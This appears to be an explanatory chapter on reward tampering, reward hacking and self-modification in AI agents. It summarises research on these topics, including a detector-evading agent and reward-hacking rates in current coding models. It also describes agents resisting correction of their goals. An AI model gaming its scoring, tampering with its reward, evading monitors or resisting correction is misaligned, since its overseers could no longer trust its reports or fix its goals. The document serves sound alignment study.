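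*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives, from the intended reward, which it would receive if everything worked as its designers hoped. An agent can make the two differ by interfering with the reward function, the function's inputs, or the people who give feedback.

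The machine-room agent might edit its reward function, the program that computes its reward, to return the top score every time. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. They also cite a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains. The rats kept pressing and forgot to eat and sleep. Researchers often call this kind of shortcut wireheading.

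An agent can also falsify the program's inputs without changing the program itself. The machine-room agent could blow cold air over the thermometers while the racks overheat. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

Many reward functions are learned from human ratings, which makes the raters part of the process too. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. If it gets the user addicted to games, the user becomes easier to predict and please, so the ratings go up. The machine-room agent could do something similar if its operators rated it on reports it wrote.

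Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming the reward function, which means exploiting a badly chosen goal. If the accounting program ignores water use and the agent wastes water to save electricity, the agent is gaming the reward function, because the program still works exactly as written.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what ideal agents would do if they could control their own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent acts on the world and also gives the box a small program, which the box applies to the observation coming back. At first the program leaves the observation unchanged.

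They considered four agents modelled on AIXI. For the agent that maximises reward, the reward is part of the observation, so it can program the box to return the maximum, 1, at every step. Let $P$ be its probability that such a box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Ignoring it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, since the reward can't exceed 1 even in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

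$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that can earn 0.8 per step honestly will use the box by the time it is about 83 percent sure that the box exists. This threshold falls as the honest reward falls, reaching 50 percent when the honest reward is zero.

An agent with a goal defined by its observations does no better, because it feeds itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success. An agent that tries to predict its observations feeds itself something easy to predict. Both stop observing their real environment when they do this, whereas the reward-maximising agent can change only the reward. Only an agent that tries to learn as much as possible about its environment avoids using the box constantly, because observations it wrote itself teach it little. Such an agent is not much help to the operators of a machine room, who want one that keeps the racks cool.

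Ring and Orseau argue for these results informally, with proofs only where they could find them. They also let the environment change the agent's code. In a simple special case, the best reward-maximising agent with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. Once the agent can set its own reward to 1, it can lose reward only by losing the code that does so.

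### Tracing the paths to reward

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to tamper. A diagram has squares for the agent's decisions, circles for other facts about the world, and diamonds for rewards, with arrows showing what can influence what. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. This requires a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through the event, to a reward. If there is no such path, the agent doesn't have the goal, however capable it is, but the existence of a path doesn't prove that it does.

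In the machine room, the agent can affect its reward in two ways. It can change a valve setting, which changes the racks' temperature, or it can issue a command that changes the accounting program's code. The operators want it to affect the reward only through the racks' temperature.

The paper's running example is a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

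$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The user wants $\theta^{\text{diamond}} = 1$ and $\theta^{\text{rock}} = -1$, but the program initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds by mistake. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. Stepping on either of two other squares flips the sign of one number. A standard learner's best plan is to set both numbers to 1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it would observe a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward would be −1.

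One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. If the machine-room agent considers editing the accounting program, it predicts how hot the racks would be afterwards and scores that prediction with the unedited program. Hot racks would still score badly, so the agent would gain nothing from the edit.

The agent's behaviour then depends on whether it considers that its function may change later. If it does, it has a reason to protect its current function, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as if its current function would govern all its later choices, it has no reason to cause or prevent a correction. It passes the user as it works, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

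Other remedies have the agent learn the reward function. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the counterfactual approach, the agent uses the function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The agent can't alter that function by changing the user's mind.

| Design | What it does in the gridworld | Main weakness |
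|---|---|---|
| Maximises observed reward | Sets both numbers to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds | Tampers whenever that pays |
| Current function, expects later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Resists correction |
| Current function, ignores later changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds | Doesn't protect its function against accidents or plan for updates |
| Direct learning | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds | Depends on a model, supplied by the designer, of how corrections relate to what the user wants |
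| Counterfactual function | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds | May ignore a real correction that the harmless policy would not have led to |

The last two designs also give the agent a reason to seek information. This is usually welcome, but the agent might interrogate the user forcefully to get it, and the diagrams don't rule that out.

Falsified inputs need a separate remedy, because an intact reward function can still receive false information. In a second version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four squares and can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Bill Hibbard suggested computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that remembers adding the diamonds knows they are fake, so it gains nothing. This works only if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly and those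 beliefs are accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* plays down the worry about accuracy, arguing that an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler and more serious ways first, as a person would who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

The assumptions behind these results don't fully hold for embedded agents. Everitt and colleagues assume that the action and observation channels are well defined and that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The accounting program violates the second assumption by warming the server it runs on, though the effect is probably too small to matter. The violation is more serious for an agent whose code others can read, like FairBot in the previous section, because it might gain by changing its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.

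Designers could also try to keep the agent away from the reward process through isolation or encryption. Everitt and colleagues don't expect such defences to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they concentrate on removing the reason to tamper.

### Storing the reward in two blocks

An ordinary simulator can't test whether an agent will tamper with its reward process, because the reward is delivered through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. Kumar and colleagues built a three-dimensional world without such a channel. An agent walks around collecting apples, and its feedback is stored in the distance between two movable blocks.

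The simulator records each reward using two blocks, a base block and an offset block. It places the offset block so that its distance from the base block's starting position equals the reward. The agent reads the reward as the current distance between the blocks. Suppose the base block starts at position 0 and the reward is 1, so the simulator places the offset block at position 1. An agent that pushes the offset block to 20 reads a reward of 20, but only until the simulator repositions the block for the next reward. An agent that drags the base block to −20 reads a reward of 21, and it will also read every later reward as 20 too high, because the simulator still measures from position 0.

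The simulator records both the feedback it wrote and the feedback the agent read, so researchers can measure the difference between them exactly. They can't directly tell deliberate tampering from clumsiness, since an agent may also knock a block aside on its way to an apple. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each agent with a baseline and measuring both how well it does the real task and how much it disturbs the blocks.

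### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this world to test a different remedy. A supervisor rates an action, taking its later consequences into account, and the agent learns from this rating, called approval. The agent can therefore pick the action with the highest expected approval without planning ahead for reward.

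Approval alone doesn't remove the problem, because an action can still corrupt the rating it receives. The paper therefore decouples the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor rates. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

Suppose the machine-room agent can do honest work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering also adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives, whatever that rating is for.

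| Action taken | Rating received for work | Rating received for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary approval learner gets ratings only for the action it takes, which are the 1 at top left and the 10 at bottom right, so its average rating is 9 higher for tampering than for work. The decoupled learner gets ratings from all four cells. If it tampers with probability $t$, its average rating is $1 + 10t$ for work and $10t$ for tampering, so work is rated higher by 1 for any $t$.

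The same calculation shows how the policy changes during learning. In a policy-gradient method, each rating pushes up the probability of the action it is about, in proportion to the rating. Let $p$ be the current probability of work, set by one adjustable number $\theta$ through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. A rating for work then changes $\theta$ in proportion to the rating times $1-p$, and a rating for tampering changes it in proportion to the rating times $-p$. On average the ordinary learner's change is

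$$p(1-p)\times 1 \;-\; (1-p)\,p \times 10 \;=\; -9\,p(1-p)$$

and the decoupled learner's is

$$p(1-p)(1+10t) \;-\; (1-p)\,p \times 10t \;=\; p(1-p)$$

Every update moves the ordinary learner towards tampering on average, and the decoupled learner towards work. Uesato and colleagues prove this for any number of actions. Write $\delta(s,k)$ for the true approval of action $k$ in situation $s$, $c$ for the offset that tampering adds, and $\pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy picks $k$. The average update is then

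$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

The offset becomes a separate term because it depends on the action taken, which is independent of the action asked about. The last factor is zero because probabilities add up to 1, so any increase for one action must come from the others. This leaves the update the agent would have received without tampering.

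In the main experiment, small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the gap between true and observed feedback ever exceeded 10. The table includes two learning methods, policy gradients and Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
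|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward learner with a protected channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The ordinary learner went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The approval learners mostly collected apples but tampered when their route took them close to a block. The protected learner disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes even though it had nothing to gain by moving them, so the decoupled policy-gradient agent did as well as could be expected.

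The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an ordinary learner that it had not seen in training. But an agent trained against the detector learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes. Similarly, after Layzell's rule blocked solutions that relied on mains hum, the search found another way around the task.

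The Q-learning version corrects for how often the agent asks about each action. Without this correction, tampering rose from 12 to 19 percent, although the feedback was the same. The incentive to tamper therefore depends on the learning rule as well as on the feedback.

These were the first experiments on tampering incentives in agents with neural networks, and they were small. Most of the figures are averages of two training runs, and the ordinary learner's tampering rate varied by 20 points across three runs. The supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human supervisor of the machine-room agent would have to judge actions the agent never took, which is harder than judging results.

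The proof also requires the corruption to add the same offset whichever action the agent asks about. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. The average rating for tampering is still $10t$, but the rating for work is now 1, so the decoupled learner moves towards tampering whenever $t$ is above 10 percent. On average, a learner that starts at 5 percent moves away from tampering, while one that starts at 50 percent moves towards it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, and suspect that weaker guarantees may hold if such actions are rare enough. In the machine room, an edit that favours one kind of action would be about as easy to make as one that adds 10 to every rating. An edit that permanently replaced every rating with the same number would leave the agent nothing to learn from.

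### Is reward what the agent is after?

All these remedies are for agents that pursue their reward, or would pursue it without the remedy. Researchers disagree about whether capable agents will pursue their reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that they will in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*.

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, explains the reasoning with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as reward. Its past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number in front of the camera. To find out which of the two it should care about, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It then receives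 the number on the paper as reward. From then on, the best-supported hypothesis is that reward comes from whatever the camera sees.

The argument has six premises.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about how its world works at least as well as a person does, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs an experiment when the likely benefit exceeds the cost.
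3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that the physical signal itself is what counts.
4. An experiment to separate that hypothesis from the intended one is possible and costs little.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why an agent with a wide range of actions couldn't achieve something, it probably can. This includes taking control of its reward.
6. An agent that is advanced enough can beat weaker ones in a contest that it is possible to win, so people could not stop it.

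The conclusion is that the agent would take over its reward signal and then protect it. The protection is alarming because more energy can always reduce the risk that something damages the camera, so the agent would compete with people for all available energy.

The premises are easier to accept for some agents than for others. A program that has only ever played chess could well be biased against hypotheses about computer memory, because a chessboard is a much simpler explanation of its rewards, and the third premise would then fail. The fourth is doubtful for an agent that only cares about the next few minutes, since even a short experiment uses up much of that time. The machine-room agent could shade one thermometer for five minutes and see whether its reward changed. For a far more capable version of that agent, the argument would depend mostly on the last two premises, which are the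 hardest to test in advance. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including short planning horizons, imitation of people and aversion to risk, but have concerns about each.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that trained agents usually don't pursue reward. In policy-gradient training, reward changes the network by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If those computations were about cooling racks, the agent comes to pursue cool racks. Training strengthens thoughts about the accounting program only if the agent was already having them when it earned reward.

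On this view, even an agent that understands its reward signal perfectly may not want to seize control of it. An agent that cares about keeping racks cool can foresee that rewarding itself for editing a file would train it to edit files at the expense of cooling the racks. Turner also rejects the inference from "training selects agents that get high reward" to "trained agents want reward". Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most humans don't make that their goal. The theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy assume that the learner tries everything often enough, which no sensible agent in the real world would do.

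Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether future agents will be more like AIXI, which explicitly maximises reward, or more like a network with trained habits. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms, and asks for theorems or experiments that would show when this is true.

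Cohen replies to Turner that some tasks can't be done well without seeking reward. For example, an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each, has to work out what produces reward in each new game and then do that. An agent that has learned this strategy might well apply it elsewhere. This is a good reply for agents that must learn new goals from reward while they work, but it is weaker for the machine-room agent, whose task stays the same for years.

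One of Turner's original arguments assumed that an agent would learn to value other things long before it had any idea of reward. Language models weaken this argument because they are pretrained on text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. For this reason, by 2025 Turner considered reward-seeking more likely than before, but still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously.

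### How often current models exploit their scoring

Most of the evidence from current models is about reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. The definition covers both gaming and tampering.

Reward hacking is common among agents that optimise code. *SpecBench* (2026) reports results on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems from programming contests. Of three models, GPT-5.1-Codex hacked least often on the graphics tasks, at 70.5 percent, but showed the largest average gaps between measured and real performance. Claude Opus 4.5 hacked most often, at 84.0 percent, with smaller gaps. Hacking rates were lower on the contest problems but still substantial.

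The gap grew as the agents took more steps. The results are consistent with a search that finds most genuine improvements early and then increasingly selects changes that raise only the score. The same kind of selection pressure produced Thompson's circuits and Layzell's radio, but here the exploitable part of the environment is the evaluation software. Having the agents review their own work reduced hacking on the graphics tasks only under a narrow range of settings, and the benefit didn't reliably carry over to other tasks.

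*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests models on tasks that involve using tools and finds exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 percent. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the highest rate on the graphics tasks, had a rate of zero here and completed 88.5 percent of the tasks. A single figure for how much a model hacks is therefore close to meaningless. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports state how the researchers counted exploits, whether the model could inspect the tests or the scoring code, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

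Comparing closely related models is more informative. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which is DeepSeek-V3 with additional reinforcement learning, had an exploit rate of 13.9 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for V3. This suggests that reinforcement learning made exploits more common, but it is only one pair of models.

The newest of these figures come from *BAITBENCH* (August 2026), which planted known shortcuts in synthetic machine-learning tasks and gave the tasks to seven leading agents. It classified 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid solutions lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents also often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid, so misunderstanding the task can't explain all of the cheating. Because the shortcuts were planted, the rate in ordinary work could be much lower.

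Most of this is what Everitt and colleagues call gaming, because the agents found unintended solutions and left the scoring process intact. Some cases come closer to tampering. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero tried to change the constraints of a task to succeed at it, especially on harder versions.

Direct tampering with a reward function seems to be much rarer. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model gradually into modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. The low rate fits the view that these models don't pursue reward for its own sake, although a model could also hold back because it expects to be caught.

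High rates of gaming don't settle the dispute. The benchmark scores were not used to update the models' weights, so the agents got no reward for raising them. Either habits from training or a general drive to score well would explain the gaming. Turner proposes a more direct test, in which an agent faces a clear choice between getting more reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting more reward. To count as reward-seeking, the agent would have to choose the reward more than 70 percent of the time in many different settings, and act on the reward signal itself, without anyone having trained or told it to maximise reward. The machine-room agent would have to choose between a perfect score in the file with the racks overheating and a score of zero with the racks cool.

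## Will an agent that can rewrite itself keep its original goals?

An agent that can edit its reward file may also be able to edit the code that defines its goal. In the machine room, both are on the same servers. If the agent rewrote its utility function to give every outcome the top score, it would have no reason to keep cooling the racks.

The best-known argument that a rational agent would avoid changing its goals comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). Omohundro argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

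*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, argues that a change to an agent's software affects everything the agent does afterwards. A faster algorithm therefore keeps helping, but a subtle change to the goal could make the agent behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. So the agent has good reason to study itself before changing anything, to state its goals explicitly and to guard them. In Omohundro's example, a book-loving agent that adopted the goal of burning books at an arsonist's suggestion would work against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it.

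This argument assumes that the agent foresees how a change would affect its behaviour and judges the result by its present goal. An agent could fail to do either.

### Actions that choose the next policy

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, test the argument in a formal model. Each action has two parts:

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\ \pi_{t+1})$$

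The part $\check{a}_t$ of an action affects the world, for example by moving a chess piece, and the part $\pi_{t+1}$ selects the policy that will choose the next action. In another version of the model, the agent selects its next utility function, $u_{t+1}$, and then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. If the agent selects its current policy or utility function again, it stays unchanged.

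Self-modification here includes an agent patching its own code, as well as accidents such as a Mars rover damaging its computer by running into a rock. It doesn't include ordinary learning, because a policy is a rule for responding to the agent's whole history. If the machine-room agent opens a valve further because last week's readings were high, it is still following the same rule.

The utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so with a discount rate of $\gamma$ an agent's total utility is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 if $\gamma = 0.9$.

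### The hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues define three agents, which differ in how they value an action at step $t$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big] \\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big] \\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]
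\end{aligned}$$

Here $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}$ is the average over futures in which the agent's present policy picks all later actions. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}$ is the average over futures in which each action comes from whatever policy the agent has installed by then. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that time, while the other two use their current utility function $u_t$ for every step.

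The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. The agent discovers a bug that lets it type a command, instead of a move, to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose honest play is worth 0.6 a step and $\gamma = 0.9$. Honest play then totals $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. After the rewrite, all moves score the same, so the agent has no reason to pick good ones. Suppose its play falls to 0.1 a step by the original measure, which gives a total of 1.

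| Agent | Value of playing honestly | Value of rewriting the function | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Leaves it alone |

According to the theorem about hedonistic agents, rewriting the function in this way is always optimal for them. No plan can be worth more than 10, because no step can score more than 1. A plan that installs the always-1 function reaches 10 whatever else the agent does. Foreseeing the bad chess that follows wouldn't deter the agent, because the new function gives that a score of 1 too. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its score, and could be hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shut it down, and the theorem doesn't establish which of these would happen.

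The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting its function. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues compare two policies that make the same moves but select different successors at one step. The agent assumes that its present policy will make all later moves whichever successor it selects, so it gives both policies the same value and may pick either. An ignorant machine-room agent that needed disk space might delete its own weights as readily as an old log. Agents built on a dualistic model are typically ignorant in this sense, so the theorem is a general form of the anvil problem.

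The realistic agent may still modify itself, but every policy it installs will act as well as the original, as measured by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. If the present policy chooses optimally, the agent won't select a successor that would blunder after a particular reply from the opponent, because it gives that reply a nonzero probability and so expects less value from the successor than from keeping the present policy. Any successor it does select therefore also chooses optimally, and the same argument applies to each later choice.

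The realistic agent does well almost by definition, because its value function is the same as the paper's measure of performance. The theorem shows that the agent's successors do well too. Hibbard (2012) had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent won't change its policy if it makes only changes that bring a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition, so their result also covers ties, which put the ignorant agent at risk. Designers therefore don't have to penalize self-modification, which would also discourage useful changes such as making code run faster.

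### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She gives up that goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. On this view, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time, because by Tuesday she no longer wants to eat the cake.

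A reply in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* uses another example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but chooses something that will prevent it.

Another reader compares the paper's argument to the theorem about hedonistic agents, since both judge a future moment by the goal the agent will have then. A co-author rejects the comparison because the paper claims only that an agent can drop a goal without breaking any rule of rationality, not that it will want to. This fairly weak claim is compatible with the formal model, in which the realistic agent keeps its goal because its value function scores the whole future by its current goal. A designer who wants that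 behaviour has to build it in or train for it, and can't rely on rationality alone to produce it.

### What the theorem leaves out

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly which policy each action will install, and they name this as the next assumption to relax. It is reasonable for a short program but not for a neural network. If the machine-room agent retrained its network on last month's logs, it would have to predict how the network would behave in situations it has never seen, after millions of its weights had changed. A realistic agent that predicts this badly may damage itself much as an ignorant one would.

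The model also assumes that self-modification has no side effects. The agent's percepts and utility may depend on what it does in the world, but not on which policy or function it installs. This assumption is false in the machine room, where retraining uses electricity and heats the rack even if the agent's behaviour stays the same.

Omohundro's own exceptions to goal preservation all violate this assumption:

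- An agent might value the time during which its stored utility function equals zero. It would maximise this by changing the stored function. Omohundro considers such a goal obscure and probably not one that anybody would want to build.
- If the utility function takes up a lot of memory, the agent might delete parts it never expects to use.
- An agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show the new function to its rivals. The threat is then credible, and it may deter attacks on the agent's original goals.

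The last case matters most because it applies whenever others can read an agent's code. They react to the goal itself, so changing the goal changes what happens to the agent.

The theorem doesn't rule out reward tampering either, because an agent can keep its original goal when that goal is the wrong one. In the chess example, the agent's original utility is the reward it receives. A realistic version of the agent would leave its utility function alone, but it might modify the chess program to report a win after every move, since the original function would rate that result very highly.

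In this model, too, the agent can change itself only through the part of its action reserved for that purpose. The model omits other causes of change, such as heat that corrupts the agent's memory or a technician who loads the wrong file. Hibbard similarly concedes that physical agents may make mistakes or be unable to stop others from corrupting them.

### When the agent's choices are slightly wrong

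The realistic agent in the theorem always picks the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study an agent that falls slightly short of this. Their "$\epsilon$-optimiser" makes choices worth at most $\epsilon$ less than the best available. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this error is 1 percent of the maximum total of 10. If the agent can modify itself, its loss can far exceed 1 percent, and in the worst case it grows exponentially until the agent achieves nothing.

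The cause is discounting. Suppose that the policy in charge at step $t$ will earn $\delta$ less from then on than the original policy would have earned. Seen from step 1, this loss counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The original choice meets its tolerance if that amount is no more than $\epsilon$, so the later loss can be as large as

$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}}$$

up to the maximum of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The machine-room agent acts every five minutes, so the limit rises quickly:

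| Steps after the start | Time elapsed | Largest expected loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 22 | 1 hour 50 minutes | 1.0 |
| 44 | 3 hours 40 minutes | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit, using a chain of policies that each select the next. With the numbers above, the first 44 policies act correctly and all later ones do the wrong thing at every step. Evaluated at the start, the loss from these later errors is only $0.9^{44} \times 10$, or about 0.097, which is within the tolerance of 0.1.

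An agent that met the same tolerance at every step would avoid the collapse. By step 40 the collapse is only five steps away, and the expected loss is about 5.9, far above the tolerance of 0.1. But only the first policy had to meet the tolerance, and at that point the collapse was so distant that the loss was only 0.097. A perfect optimiser would reject even that loss, so it would never start such a chain.

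Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same 1 percent tolerance, a total loss is possible after only about 38 hours. If the operators cared that little about the future, the loss wouldn't matter, since it is small by their own measure. But designers often discount because long-term planning is too hard to compute, even though they still care whether the racks stay cool later.

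The limit also applies only on average. Suppose a successor would fail completely after a sensor reading that has a 1 percent chance of coming next. The failure would mean a loss of 9, but the expected loss is only 0.09, so the agent could accept this successor too.

Mistakes in what the agent knows don't grow in this way when it modifies itself, because a perfect optimiser keeps acting on the same slightly wrong goal or beliefs. If its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10, however long it runs. If its probabilities for the next percept are wrong by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65.

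These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will decline like this. In their model, no operators can correct the agent, and the agent can make any modification at any time. In a real machine room, people would probably notice the hot racks. But every real agent optimises imperfectly, so the reassuring 2016 theorem doesn't apply to any of them.

### Accepting only proven improvements

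A much stricter rule for self-modification is older than either model. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine begins with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function.

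The search tests pairs of a new program and a proof until it finds a proof that, at some time $t_1$,

$$u(\text{switch to the new program}) > u(\text{keep the present program})$$

A simple built-in routine then checks whether there is still time to switch at $t_1$, and if so, hands control to the new program.

If the machine keeps its present program, it also keeps searching for rewrites, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for any rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each accepted change globally optimal, given the axioms and the initial search method. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old one, which makes Omohundro's goal preservation a rule.

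The rule would also stop the slow decline that Tětek and colleagues describe. Schmidhuber's usual utility function adds up expected reward over the machine's remaining lifetime without discounting. A failure four hours away therefore counts in full, and the machine can't accept a rewrite that is only nearly good enough.

A Gödel machine has to ignore every change it can't prove is an improvement. In any given system, some true statements have no proof, and others have proofs that are too long to find in time. The Löbian obstacle also makes it hard for the machine to approve a successor that relies on the same kind of proof. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. This is unconvincing, because engineers routinely adopt changes after testing them. Google put AlphaEvolve's faster matrix code into production because it performed well in measurements,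 without first having to prove that nothing better would turn up later.

The proofs also apply only to the hardware that the axioms describe. Schmidhuber acknowledges that physical hardware makes errors and suggests a version of the machine that proves only how probable a result is. This version is more realistic, but each rewrite it accepts has some chance of being a mistake.

### Keeping a mistaken goal

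An agent that protects its goal will also protect it from people who want to correct it. Suppose the designers of the machine-room agent forgot to include water use in its utility function. Wasteful cooling scores 0.8 per step under that function, or 8 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. The operators notice the water bill and prepare a corrected function. The agent would save water under the new function, but its cooling would then score only 0.5 per step under the old one, or 5 in total.

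A realistic agent judges the correction by the old function, so accepting it means losing 3 units of value. The agent would give up anything worth less than that to prevent the change. Showing it the water bill wouldn't help, because the old function gives water no value. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance first among the problems with realistic agents.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) extends the point to the people who set and enforce an agent's goals. It argues that if they stand between the agent and its goal, the agent has a formally derived incentive to change how they set and enforce its goals. The theorem does not go that far, because in the 2016 model only the agent can change its utility function, and there are no operators to resist. Resistance follows from the realistic agent's value function only if the model also includes operators and gives the agent a way to stop them.

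An ignorant agent wouldn't resist a new function, because it doesn't foresee that the function would change its behaviour. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, the design that accepted the user's correction also lacked this foresight. An agent that has it protects its goal against both accidents and corrections, since both look like damage when judged by its current goal.

The agent may also resist learning. Some designs start with a rough utility function and refine it as the agent learns what people want. A realistic agent would judge those refinements by the rough function it has now, so it would want to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove the code that makes it try actions at random, since random actions usually lower expected utility.

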